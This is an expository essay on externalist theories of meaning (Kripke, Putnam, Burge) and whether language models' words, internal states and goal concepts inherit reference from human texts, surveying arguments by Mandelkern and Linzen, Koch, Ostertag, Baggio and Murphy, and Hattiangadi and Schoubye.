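# Externalist theories of meaning applied to AI: what a system's words, internal states and goals refer to

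## Externalism about meaning and the two questions it raises for AI

Semantic externalism is the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on facts outside the speaker or thinker, such as the word's history, the speaker's surroundings and how other people use the word. Philosophers developed its modern form in the 1970s with human beings in mind. Some now ask whether it also applies to artificial intelligence, especially language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. If it does, a chatbot's word "cancer" could be about cancer even though the program has had no contact with a patient. Facts outside the system might also determine what the words in a goal people give it refer to, however much the system's picture of the world later changes.

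### Reference and what fixes it

The extension of a word is the set of things it is true of. Hilary Putnam's *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975) introduces the term with the word "rabbit", whose extension is the set of all rabbits. Reference is the relation between a word and the things in its extension, or between a proper name and its bearer. Content is broader and covers everything that a word, sentence or internal state represents, including what it refers to. Two phrases can have the same extension but differ in meaning. Putnam's example is "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which have the same extension if every creature with a heart also has a kidney and vice versa.

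A learner can look up what "rabbit" refers to in a dictionary, but the entry doesn't explain why the word refers to those animals. That question belongs to metasemantics, the theory of what makes a word or state have the content it has. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) separates the two questions with a story about a mortgage. A bank's AI system gives an applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550, and the bank turns her down. When Lucie asks what "550" means, the bank can readily answer that it rates her creditworthiness as very poor. When she asks what makes the number mean that, the bank can only show her the system's wiring and the record of its training, and she can't see how either one answers her question.

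Semantic internalists look for the answer inside the individual. Putnam traces their approach to an old assumption, which he calls methodological solipsism, that no psychological state, properly so called, requires anyone to exist besides the person who is in it. Jealousy in the ordinary sense fails this test, since a man can't be jealous of his neighbor unless the neighbor exists. Putnam calls the states that pass it narrow. On the traditional view that he attacks, a speaker's narrow state settles what a word means to that speaker, and the meaning settles the extension, so two people who match in every narrow respect must refer to the same things. Externalists deny that they must, though they can grant that what goes on in the head matters a good deal to reference.

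For proper names, the traditional view was usually a description theory. *The Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference* (2023) distinguishes two versions. In the stronger version, a description that the speaker associates with a name gives the name's meaning and picks out its bearer; in the weaker version, the description only picks out the bearer. In both, "Gödel" refers to whoever fits the speaker's description.

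### Kripke: names and their history

Saul Kripke used an invented case to argue against this theory in *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave at Princeton in 1970. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only one thing about him, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that a man named Schmidt actually did the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and has been credited with the proof ever since. Schmidt then fits the description, so the description theory implies that everyone who says "Gödel" is talking about Schmidt. Kripke held that they are talking about Gödel, and are saying something false about him when they credit him with the proof.

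Similar cases occur in real life. Many people know of Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms for the natural numbers, and Kripke had heard that Dedekind found them first. Yet nobody concludes that "Peano" names Dedekind. Other speakers have no description that singles anyone out. Someone who knows only that Feynman is "a physicist or something", and cannot tell him from his colleague Gell-Mann, can still use the name to talk about Feynman.

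In Kripke's alternative, a name starts with a first naming, or "baptism", as when parents name a baby or someone points at a star and names it. The first naming can also use a description. The astronomer Leverrier may have named Neptune as the cause of certain disturbances in the orbits of other planets, before anyone had seen it. The name then passes from speaker to speaker, each of whom must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from. A present speaker may have forgotten where the name came from and may be wrong about nearly everything the bearer did, but still refers to the bearer because a causal chain of uses leads back to the first naming.

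A speaker can even be mistaken about the chain itself without changing what the name refers to. Kripke imagines a speaker who picked up "Cicero" from Smith, who uses it for the Roman orator. The speaker later comes to think that he got it from Jones, who uses the same name for a German spy. He still refers to the orator, because the reference depends on where he actually got the name rather than where he thinks he got it.

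Kripke said he had given a better picture of how names refer, not a theory. A chain runs from children's talk of Santa Claus back to a historical saint, yet the children probably do not refer to the saint. Similarly, a teacher who tells a class that "George Smith" squared the circle, using the first name that comes to mind, may happen to use his neighbor's name. Kripke doubted that the pupils thereby acquire a false belief about the neighbor. So only some of these chains carry reference, and he offered no complete rule for identifying them. This rarely causes trouble with ordinary speakers, but a rule would be more useful for a machine that has learned names from billions of sentences without being introduced to anyone.

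### Putnam: surroundings and experts

Putnam made a similar case for words that stand for kinds of thing. His best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth, where people even speak English. The one difference is that its lakes and taps contain XYZ instead of H2O. XYZ is Putnam's abbreviation for a long and complicated chemical formula, and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody could tell the liquid from water.

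The argument depends on being set in 1750, when no one on either planet knew the chemical makeup of what they called "water". Oscar1 on Earth and Oscar2 on Twin Earth are alike in appearance, feelings and private thoughts, and each says "water". Although their narrow psychological states are the same, Oscar1's word has H2O as its extension and Oscar2's has XYZ, because their surroundings differ.

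Putnam argues that the word "water" on Earth already excluded XYZ in 1750, before chemists could tell the two liquids apart. His argument starts from how people teach the word. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means, roughly, that anything counts as water if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, provided that the glass holds what the community generally calls "water". Finding out whether another sample is the same liquid can take any amount of research. An Earth speaker of 1750 who called XYZ "water" would therefore have been mistaken, though nobody at the time could have caught the mistake. Later chemists corrected a belief about water without narrowing the word's extension.

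Putnam takes his second example from ordinary life. He says he cannot tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of one is exactly the same as his concept of the other. Yet when he says "elm" he refers to elms, because other people know the difference and he uses the word as they do. This is deference, which is using a word to mean whatever others, often experts, mean by it. Similarly, many people wear or sell gold rings, but only some need to know how to test the metal. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labor and conjectures that every linguistic community has it for at least some of its terms. He allows that other words, such as "chair", don't involve it.

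The two examples differ in what fixes a word's reference. In 1750 the liquid around Oscar1 made his word "water" refer to H2O. Deference to living experts can't explain this, because there were no experts on water then. In the elm case, other speakers fix the reference. The distinction will matter for machines, since a program that learns only from text has no direct contact with trees but takes its words from a community that includes botanists.

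Both examples, if they succeed, show that narrow psychological states do not determine extension, but they leave open whether some part of meaning is internal. Putnam notes that a defender of the traditional view can give up either the claim that psychological state determines meaning or the claim that meaning determines extension. If she gives up the second, Oscar1 and Oscar2 share a meaning, and the difference in extension comes from their planets.

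### Burge: "arthritis"

Tyler Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended the argument from words to thoughts. His example has three steps. In the first, a man has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it, including that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles. He also comes to fear that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

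The second step changes only the man's community. His physical history, including his pains and the words he speaks and hears, stays the same up to the moment he reports his fear, but doctors and dictionaries now also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, so the standard use covers his. The last step describes what he thinks in that setting. The word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis there, and he has no other word that does, so it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. He therefore believes something other than that he has arthritis in his thigh, and the social environment alone accounts for the difference.

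According to a review of Burge's essay collection *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge's view corrects Putnam's slogan that meanings "just ain't in the head". Burge holds that content is in the head, and that outside facts help make it the content it is.

An internalist can answer that the man has a private concept that covers thighs, and that what he told the doctor was true. But then it is odd that he backs down. He behaves like someone who meant by "arthritis" what the doctor means and got the facts wrong. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, argues that the example comes nowhere near showing what both internalists and externalists have taken it to show. *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* describes externalism as the received view in semantics, but that view doesn't settle whether psychology must be individualistic. In Burge's story the man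 has the same dispositions to speak and act in both communities. If content can differ while behavior stays the same, someone who wants to predict behavior may have little use for the difference.

### How a language model is made, and what in it might have content

A language model is a neural network, a large collection of simple mathematical units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Developers train one in two broad stages. In the first, called pretraining, they gather a huge body of text from encyclopedias, books, academic articles, websites and computer code, and a program cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4's program, for example, cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that the network's task is to predict the next token from the ones before it. After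 each attempt, the training procedure adjusts the connections to make the right token more likely, and it repeats this over trillions of tokens. In the second stage, people or other programs score or rank the model's answers, and further adjustments make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Many recent systems also take in images.

Suppose a laboratory uses such a model to look for cancer treatments. The word "cancer" appears in the model's reports, and one can ask whether this output word refers to cancer. One can also ask whether the model's internal state, the pattern of activity in the network as it processes the word, represents cancer or anything else. There is also a goal concept, which is a concept that forms part of what people have built, trained or told the system to bring about. Here it is the "cancer" in the instruction to find cancer treatments.

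An answer for a system's words need not hold for its internal states or goals. In Cappelen and Dever's story, Lucie's bank has no doubt that the final output, "550", is about her credit. When she points to the number 13,483, which a single unit in the middle of the network produced, the bank replies that this number means nothing by itself. The bank may be wrong about that, but its position is coherent. Goal concepts are even harder to identify, because the goal might lie in the wording of an instruction, in the scores that the developers gave during training, or in some state of the network, and these may not agree.

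*Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (Kripke 1977) distinguishes what a speaker refers to from what the speaker's words refer to. In Kripke's example, someone sees Jones in the distance, mistakes him for Smith and says that Smith is raking the leaves. The name "Smith" still refers to Smith, although the speaker was, in a sense, referring to Jones. In Smit's summary (*Speaker's reference, semantic reference and public reference*, 2018), the conventions of the language determine what the words refer to, and the speaker's referent is the object the speaker wishes to talk about. Kripke's own definition of the speaker's referent, quoted in the course notes *Kripke on Donnellan*, adds that the speaker believes the object meets the conditions for being what the words refer to.

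Many people would deny that a language model has wishes or beliefs. Word reference does not, at least on its face, depend on them, so a model's word "Peano" might refer to Peano even if the model itself refers to no one. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accordingly ask only about the words. Smit's third notion, the public referent, is whatever best fits the evidence available to an audience about what the speaker has in mind. Users easily miss the difference between word and speaker reference because they nearly always find a good candidate for a chatbot's public referent, and would find one whether or not the program had anything in mind.

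### The two questions

The first question is whether the words and internal states of AI systems get their content from outside the system, as Kripke, Putnam and Burge argued that human words and thoughts get theirs from outside the person. A model gets its vocabulary from people whose words have the history that these theories require for reference. Philosophers disagree about whether the model joins the chain of use that connects those words to their referents or only produces strings that look like people's words. The answer may be different for words than for internal states.

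The second question is whether external anchoring, the fixing of reference by causal or social facts outside the system, would keep a system's goals in place under reinterpretation. Reinterpretation is a change the system itself makes in what it takes one of its goal concepts to cover. A system instructed to prevent harm might revise its view of what harm is as it learns more, or might even arrive at a model of the world in which the terms of its goal no longer appear (an ontological crisis). Twin Earth gives some reason to hope that anchoring would help, because "water" went on referring to the same liquid after chemists overturned what people believed about it. But what a concept refers to is separate from what a system is disposed to pursue. Burge's patient has the same dispositions in both communities, though his thoughts are about different diseases.

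## The view that language models inherit reference from human texts

### The argument from form

During pretraining, a text-only language model receives only strings of tokens, so it gets the word "apple" without ever being shown an apple. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on form (the marks and the patterns they occur in) cannot, even in principle, learn meaning.

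Bender and Koller illustrate the point with a story about an octopus, which Koch (2025) retells in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*. A superintelligent octopus learns English by eavesdropping on people on land, until it can perfectly simulate how they use the word "coconut". Bender and Koller hold that it still doesn't know what the word means, because it has never been on land and so can't connect what people say about coconuts with coconuts. But according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-technology researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

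Learning what a word means is different from using a word that refers. As Mandelkern and Linzen point out, Bender and Koller mainly ask whether a system can learn how words relate to the world, and do not directly consider whether its output could be meaningful without that learning. Putnam never learned to tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms. So someone could accept everything Bender and Koller say about what the octopus knows and still hold that its word "coconut" refers to coconuts.

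A sceptic can also use the argument to deny that a model's words refer to anything. The sceptic reasons that an arrangement of symbols doesn't determine what the symbols stand for, and that a model has only arrangements of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen set out to refute this argument.

### Ants, Luke and Izzy

Their reply starts with a case adapted from Putnam, in which ants crossing the sand at a picnic happen to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, a text message with the same words arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. Luke's claim can be about Peano only if his word "Peano" refers to Peano.

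Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference between Luke and the ants by the history of the word. Luke's "Peano" came to him through a series of uses that goes back to Peano, and the ants' trail has no such history. To rule out Luke's knowledge as the explanation, they give him almost none about Peano. He had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article crediting him with the proof. That is his only substantive belief about Peano, and it is false of Peano but true of Gödel. Luke also doesn't need to know what people called Peano in his lifetime. If their contemporaries had called both men "Georg Kreisel" and later generations had given them their present names, Luke would still refer to Peano.

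A model trained on the sentence that Luke read might produce the same false claim. The model has had no experience of Peano and can't tell him from Gödel, but the same was true of Luke. If Luke's word refers because of where it came from, lack of experience doesn't by itself prevent the model's word from referring. Form alone doesn't determine reference, as the sceptic says, but a model gets more than form, because the people who wrote its training texts used "Peano" to refer to Peano. The strings have that history whether or not the model can detect it, just as Luke's word has its history although he is wrong about where it leads.

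Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion is conditional, and they state the condition in two ways. In their preprint, the model's "Peano" refers to Peano if the model is part of a linguistic community whose use of the name goes back to him. In the version published in 2024, the word refers if it goes back to Peano through the right kind of causal-historical chains. The later wording allows a word to have the right history even if the system that produces it doesn't belong to a linguistic community. They don't claim to have a decisive argument that models meet either condition, but they think the dispute should be about whether models do, rather than about experience or knowledge of the referent.

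Mandelkern and Linzen close with the case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send sensible messages, such as "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. They presume that most people would say he has joined the speech community and refers to Peano.

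Izzy's case shows that isolation from the world need not prevent reference. It is weaker evidence that models can refer, because Izzy has a human mind and presumably wants to end his isolation. Someone who thinks reference requires a mind can accept that Izzy refers and still deny that a model's words do. The same applies to Luke, who knows very little about Peano but understands what names are for.

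### Koch: how training could pass reference on

For the model's word to continue the chain, something has to connect its uses to the earlier ones in the way reference requires. Koch looks for this connection in the training process. He divides Kripke's picture into reference-fixing, which is the first naming, and reference-transmission, which is everything after it. A text-only model can't name anything by pointing, but it could introduce a name by a description, and users could then adopt it. Most of the words it produces already have referents, however, so the main question is whether it can take part in transmission.

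Kripke requires that someone who learns a name intend to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from. This excludes someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides it would be a nice name for his pet aardvark. Koch assumes that language models have no mental states, and so no intentions, which seems to exclude them too. But he thinks the requirement is there to keep later uses of a name referring to the same thing as earlier ones, and that anything else that did this would be enough.

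Koch argues that a language model inherits reference through pretraining. By learning to predict human texts, the network comes to use "Napoleon" as their writers do. Human learners maintain this continuity by intending to follow existing usage, whereas developers design the model's training to produce it. Koch thinks the later stages of training play a much smaller part in how the model acquires language. He adds that the continuity is contingent, because someone could train a system to depart from human usage. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues instead that borrowing a word's reference requires an intention to defer to others' usage.

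Even if intentions are unnecessary, there is a difficulty, because training directly preserves only a pattern of words, and Twin Earth shows that the same pattern can go with different referents. Koch can answer that the pattern doesn't have to fix the reference by itself. Suppose that one developer trained a model on texts from Earth and another trained a model on word-for-word identical texts from Twin Earth. An externalist should welcome the result that the two networks could be the same in every detail even though the first model's "water" would come from people who were talking about H2O and the second's from people who were talking about XYZ.

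Made-up names are harder for Koch to explain. A model may combine a plausible first name and surname for the author of a nonexistent book, and a real person may happen to have that name. This resembles Kripke's example of a teacher who said "George Smith" at random and so said nothing about his neighbor of that name. The training texts may contain both parts of the name many times without any chain running from the model's output to that person. So Koch's mechanism covers names that a model has taken from its texts, but not some strings that merely look like names. A user can also tell a chatbot to call his pet aardvark "Napoleon", and the chatbot will do so. Koch allows for names picked up from a user in this way, though the new reference would stay within that chat, because most current models don't train on what users type.

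Koch limits his conclusion to proper names and what he calls, following the philosopher Christian Nimtz, paradigm terms. A paradigm term applies to whatever is the same as certain examples in the relevant respect, as "water" does on Putnam's account. Other paradigm terms include "gold", "tiger" and "electron", and Koch adds terms for social kinds such as "money" and "point guard". He also requires that the training data be large and good enough. His conclusion concerns what the words refer to, and he leaves open whether the model itself refers to anything.

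Koch also tries to show that his result doesn't depend on Kripke's version of the causal theory. On Gareth Evans's rival version, a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. Evans took this information to consist of beliefs and other mental states. Koch suggests that a model's nearest equivalent is the statistical data it got from people's texts about the words that surround the name. The name in the model's output would then refer to the dominant source of those people's information. He describes this as a rough sketch, and it borrows Cappelen and Dever's idea of removing the specifically human features from such theories.

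### Ostertag: why "water" does not refer to oxygen

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, rejects what he calls naive externalism, the view that a word's history grounds its reference independently of speakers' intentions. He grants that Mandelkern and Linzen never explicitly endorse this view, but he thinks their optimism that language models' words can refer depends on it.

Ostertag's argument relies on contrastivism, the theory that anyone who asks why something happened is asking, openly or tacitly, why it happened rather than something else. His example is paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis. If someone asks why John got paresis when José and Maryan did not, it is a good answer that John had untreated syphilis and they didn't, even though only about one in ten people with untreated syphilis get paresis. The untreated syphilis is a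 difference-maker, something present in John's case and absent from the others. A difference-maker can be just one part of the full cause.

The history of the word "water" explains why it refers on Earth to H2O and not to XYZ, a lookalike liquid somewhere else, because H2O figures in that history and XYZ doesn't. But history doesn't explain why the word refers to H2O rather than to oxygen, one of its components. Every sample of water that anyone has ever pointed at also contained oxygen, so both figure in the word's history. Ostertag concludes that history is only a partial ground of reference.

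He considers several repairs. Tracing the word back to H2O doesn't help, because it traces back to oxygen too. Ordinary speakers might defer to chemists, who use "water" for pure samples of H2O and never for pure samples of oxygen, but chemists also use the word when they ask for a glass of impure drinking water. If ordinary speakers defer only to what chemists say in scientific exchanges, the naive externalist has to explain how their deference is limited to those exchanges without any relevant beliefs or abilities on their part. The philosopher Michael Weisberg has noted that even in the laboratory, a chemist who wants a warm bath for a reaction means something looser by "water" than one whose study is sensitive to isotopes.

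One could deny that every why-question contains a hidden contrast. Ostertag answers that his point still holds, because once everyone in the conversation knows that the chain leads back to oxygen as well as to H2O, pointing to the chain no longer explains anything.

A better reply uses Koch's division. The oxygen puzzle isn't specific to machines, since it arises for Oscar1's word "water" as much as for a chatbot's. Something must have made the human word refer to the liquid. On Putnam's account, speakers counted as water whatever was the same liquid as their samples, and oxygen gas isn't that liquid. Whatever the right account is, it concerns how people fixed the word's reference, which a model doesn't have to do again. The difference-maker that explains why the model's "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen is that the model got the word from people who were using it to refer to H2O.

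This reply explains the model's reference by the reference of human words, so it doesn't explain what reference is. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes the related objection that appealing to history risks making reference look like nothing more than a line from an output token back through the training data to an object. Defenders of inheritance can accept this objection, because their view requires that human words refer, and Mandelkern and Linzen already speak of histories "of referential use". But they still have to explain what makes a link in the chain pass on reference, since the chain from "Santa Claus" back to the saint apparently does not.

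Ostertag and Koch are closer than they first appear. Ostertag accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models can have referential intentions, or if reference does not require deference. He doubts that either condition holds, whereas Koch thinks that training can take the place of the intention.

### Baggio and Murphy: reference from the inside

The most thorough internalist reply comes from Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*. They agree that it matters in practice whether a model's words refer. If a model's biography of Peano includes the sentence "Peano taught in Bologna", and "Peano" refers to no one, then readers can't say that the sentence itself is false, only that it is false on some reader's interpretation. Baggio and Murphy also accept externalist reasoning about proper names and natural kind terms. They object to extending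 it to the rest of the language, and go on to object to externalism itself.

Words such as "democracy", "love" and "mathematics" have histories of use, but in their view those histories lead back to concepts, which organize information from people's minds and bodies, rather than to an object or event. "Here", "now" and "us" raise another problem, because their reference depends on who is speaking and where. A model isn't anywhere in the sense that would let "here" pick out its location.

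Defenders of the view would do best to concede much of this. Koch claims only that models inherit reference for names and paradigm terms, although he includes social kinds, which would let him argue about "democracy". Human speakers don't inherit the referent of "here" through a chain either. It depends on the setting of each use, so a model's trouble with "here" is no evidence that its "Peano" fails to refer. The concession matters for goals, though. "Cancer" behaves much like "gold", so the argument from inheritance covers it fairly well. "Harm" may be more like "democracy", in which case a model could inherit a clear referent for one word in its instructions and not for another.

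Baggio and Murphy also object that a model's tokens often aren't the kinds of things that have a history of use. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and nobody has ever used "lessness" to talk about anything. This seems to be their weakest objection, because what matters is that words go in and come out, whatever form they take in between. Luke's text message reached his friend as a series of electrical signals, which weren't words either.

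Baggio and Murphy's deeper objection concerns the speaker's mind. They adopt meta-internalism, a position from the philosophers Daniel Cohnitz and Jussi Haukioja. A meta-internalist can accept that surroundings help determine what "water" refers to, but holds that the speaker's mental states determine whether surroundings matter for a given word. If a speaker used "water" for any clear liquid that people can drink, his word would apply to XYZ as well, whatever the chemistry of his planet. Baggio and Murphy hold that models lack the cognitive systems that determine whether surroundings matter to what a person's words refer to. They ultimately deny that words refer at all and say, following P. F. Strawson, that people do the referring, using intentions and a model of the world.

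If no words refer, then Luke's "Peano" doesn't refer either, so denying reference doesn't distinguish Luke from a chatbot. Mandelkern and Linzen could instead ask whether the chatbot's sentence has the same relation to Peano as Luke's does. Baggio and Murphy come close to agreeing that it does. They suggest saying that a model's output is "about" the same subject matter as the same sentence written by a person, even though the model can't refer. That may be enough for someone checking a biography.

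Meta-internalism is harder to answer, because it concerns what Mandelkern and Linzen set aside. But it excludes models only if nothing in them can do what the speaker's mental states do. A chatbot that is told Gödel proved the theorem will usually withdraw its claim about Peano, rather than insist that by "Peano" it meant whoever proved the theorem. Burge's patient responded to his doctor's correction in the same way. A defender of inherited reference can argue that whatever disposes a model to respond like this has the role that meta-internalists reserve for mental states. Baggio and Murphy would presumably reply that it only imitates mental states.

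They also ask externalists to suppose that a model was trained solely on photographs of ant trails that had spelled out English sentences by accident, and that it became as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia. They consider it fairly obvious that nothing of philosophical interest would follow. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree that this model's words wouldn't refer, because the trails have no history of use. The two models might produce identical text and still differ in reference. Externalists draw a similar conclusion from Twin Earth, and it counts against externalism only for someone who already thinks that what goes on inside a system settles what its words refer to.

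### Who belongs to a speech community?

Mandelkern and Linzen's main evidence that chatbots belong to the speech community is that chatbots talk and interact in apparently ordinary ways. They call this evidence only prima facie, and they admit that they use "speech community" in an idealized sense. Baggio and Murphy object that the notion is too vague to explain what words refer to. The case of Luke suggests that the standard for a single name must be low, since he met it by reading one sentence. But Luke already spoke English, and it is less clear how a newcomer becomes a speaker of a language.

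Exposure to texts can't be enough to make a model a member of the linguistic community. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, imagines a model that has learned nothing from its training except that capital letters often follow full stops. It has the same causal connection to its texts as a successful model. Søgaard uses the case to argue that such a connection isn't enough for understanding, which requires more than word reference does, but it would also be strange to count this model as a member of the community. A natural remedy is to require some ability to draw the inferences that other speakers draw, such as the inference from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". Mandelkern and Linzen are willing to consider such a requirement, and they expect models to meet it because models are best at learning connections between words. Membership would then depend partly on what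 goes on inside the system, which an externalist can allow. Søgaard thinks that both internal and external causes give models' words their reference, with names depending more on chains of communication and color words more on a model's internal representation of the world.

A stricter proposal requires a member of a language community to take part in exchanges with other members. Søgaard reports Patrick Butlin's view that chatbots can share human concepts because they learn from the people they talk to, but plain language models can't. One of Butlin's criteria is deference to experts. If a chatbot learns that experts don't apply a concept to certain things, it must be disposed to stop applying it to them. Søgaard objects by imagining a language model that already handles dialogue so well that the training meant to turn it into a chatbot changes none of its connections. The model and the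 chatbot are then identical, but on Butlin's view only the chatbot understands language. If people copied both across the internet, some of the identical copies would understand language and others wouldn't, which Søgaard finds absurd.

An externalist has less reason to be troubled, since Oscar1 and Oscar2 also match in every narrow respect. But both Oscars refer to something. It is harder to accept that one of two identical files contains a speaker's words and the other contains mere marks, when they differ only in a stage of training that had no effect. This favors testing what a system is disposed to do when people correct it, since identical copies would pass or fail together.

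Baggio and Murphy also ask what exactly would belong to the speech community. People who use a chatbot deal with a character that the model simulates, and perhaps the character is a better candidate than the network. Baggio and Murphy compare the situation to Codsworth, a robot in the *Fallout* games that has the recorded voice of a man long dead and only seems to belong to a community of speakers. The choice between character and network may not matter much for what the words refer to, because both produce the same words. Membership may also be unnecessary. Mandelkern and Linzen note that Lederman and Mahowald deny that models belong to human speech communities but hold that the models' words refer.

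If a model belongs to any community, it probably belongs to many, because its training texts come from many. Mandelkern and Linzen accept this. In the published version they discuss the sentence "Kim won't eat the kiwi", where "kiwi" could refer to a fruit or a bird. A reader can usually tell which from the neighboring words, and researchers have found that a model's internal activity for an ambiguous word falls into separate clusters for its different senses.

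This works for "kiwi" because people write different things about fruit and birds. It wouldn't work for the cases that made externalism famous. Suppose that half of a model's training texts came from Burge's second community, where doctors apply "arthritis" to ailments of the thigh as well as the joints. Most sentences containing the word would look the same in both halves, and nothing in the context would show which extension the model's "arthritis" had inherited. If a user from one community had used the word first, the model's use might take its reference from the user's. Otherwise the reference could be indeterminate. In the preprint, Mandelkern and Linzen allow that models may have a great deal of such indeterminacy, but reply that human speakers have it too, on a smaller scale. The difference in scale could matter for a word such as "harm", which communities apply differently and which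 developers may put into a system's instructions.

People also learn words from models. *Technohybridism* (2026) observes that the debate has concentrated on whether models acquire meaning from the community, and has left open how the community's practices change when model outputs re-enter them. Learning words from models also bears on whether models are members of the linguistic community. Suppose someone first sees the name "Peano" in a chatbot's answer and passes it on to a friend. If chatbots are not links in the causal chain, a causal theorist has to explain how the friend's word refers to Peano, perhaps by appealing to the first person's intention to use the name as other people do.

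## The view that reference needs intentions models lack

### Kripke's condition and the aardvark

On Kripke's account, someone who receives a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. A man who names his pet aardvark "Napoleon" doesn't meet this condition. He got the name from people who were talking about the emperor, but he uses it to refer to the aardvark. So a word's history doesn't by itself determine what a speaker refers to with it.

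The example shows only that a contrary intention breaks the chain, since the aardvark's owner has decided to use the name for something new. It doesn't show that the chain also breaks when a speaker has no intention either way. A language model without intentions would be such a speaker, because it would intend neither to preserve the reference of "Napoleon" nor to give the name to an aardvark. Its "Napoleon" can still refer to the emperor if reference requires only that nothing has interfered with the inherited use. If reference requires an actual deferential intention, meaning an intention to use the word with the same reference as those from whom one learned it, the model's "Napoleon" refers to nobody.

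The philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye defend and extend the stricter requirement in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Kripke's condition applies when someone learns a name, but they think a speaker usually needs an intention each time she uses a word. They argue that an expression has a meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and other attitudes, and that language models don't have those attitudes. They conclude that the outputs of language models, even the useful ones, mean nothing.

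### Why a word might need a speaker's intention

The case for the first premise starts from ambiguous words. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally think she is talking about one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat her word referred to, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it the other way.

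Pronouns and many adjectives raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses and either could own them. If Malik is five years old and 130 centimeters tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if she is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think only the speaker's intention could plausibly determine which reading is correct.

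So far the cases show only that a speaker's intention determines which of a word's existing meanings she uses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue more generally that words need intentions to mean anything. Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves, and people could have given them any of endlessly many meanings. Convention fixes one, but conventions differ between communities, so something has to determine which conventions govern a particular use. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English. The speaker's intention determines which of the two she is speaking, but she can't say the sentence to Canadians in Toronto and mean the back of a car, because she has no reason to expect them to understand.

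A critic can accept all these cases and still reject the conclusion. If nothing settles whether a model's "bat" refers to mammals or to sports equipment, the word is still indeterminate between those two, whereas an ant trail isn't about either. Another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's cases helps the critic. Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, doesn't know which kind the speaker had in mind, and later reports that someone said a bat was stuck there. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the first speaker's intention settles what she has reported and that she may not know what it was, but they consider such uses rare among people. Someone who thinks that models inherit reference can reply that models use words this way nearly all the time. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would presumably answer that Sita at least intends to pass on what she heard.

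### Whether a model could have such intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have implicit attitudes in mind. They don't expect speakers to think about conventions whenever they talk, since children couldn't do that. An English speaker who understands both senses of "bat" has a concept for each. If her concept of the mammal leads her to say "bat", she implicitly intends to refer to the mammal.

They give several reasons for thinking a language model has nothing like this. A program cuts text into tokens, which are frequent strings of characters and need not be units of meaning. The token "bat" is first converted into the same vector, a list of numbers, whether the writer meant the animal or the club. From then on the network works only with vectors. Engineers have trained networks of the same design on images, proteins and brain scans, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that anything in the network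 registers that its vectors stand for words. Since training rewards predicting tokens, they think any implicit beliefs it produced would be about which tokens tend to occur together.

They also compare how Sita and a model would answer a question about getting from Jackson Heights, a neighborhood in Queens, to New York University. Sita remembers facts about trains and stations and looks for words that express them. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats. Sita chooses among phrases that would all express the same belief, whereas the model's choices can lead to answers that contradict one another.

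The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks. A token starts as the same vector each time, but the network then changes that vector repeatedly in response to the surrounding tokens. These changes produce the separate clusters of activity that researchers have found for the different senses of an ambiguous word. If one cluster leads a model to write about caves and the other about cricket, the two clusters play at least part of the role that Hattiangadi and Schoubye assign to Sita's two concepts.

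Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that vectors, like marks on paper, are open to many interpretations. But that argument might also imply that people lack intentions. As the blogger anotherpanacea points out in *Denotation Without Answerability*, a description of neurons firing doesn't mention intentions either, yet people have them. So an accurate account of a system's mechanism can't by itself show that the system has no intentions.

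The contradictory answers are better evidence, because intentions ought to be fairly stable. Millière and Buckner similarly observe that a model answering as a bird scientist will tend to give correct information about birds, but as a conspiracy theorist it may write that birds are really robots. But the model appears to use "birds" to refer to birds in both roles. Its claims about them change, but a deferential intention only has to keep the reference the same.

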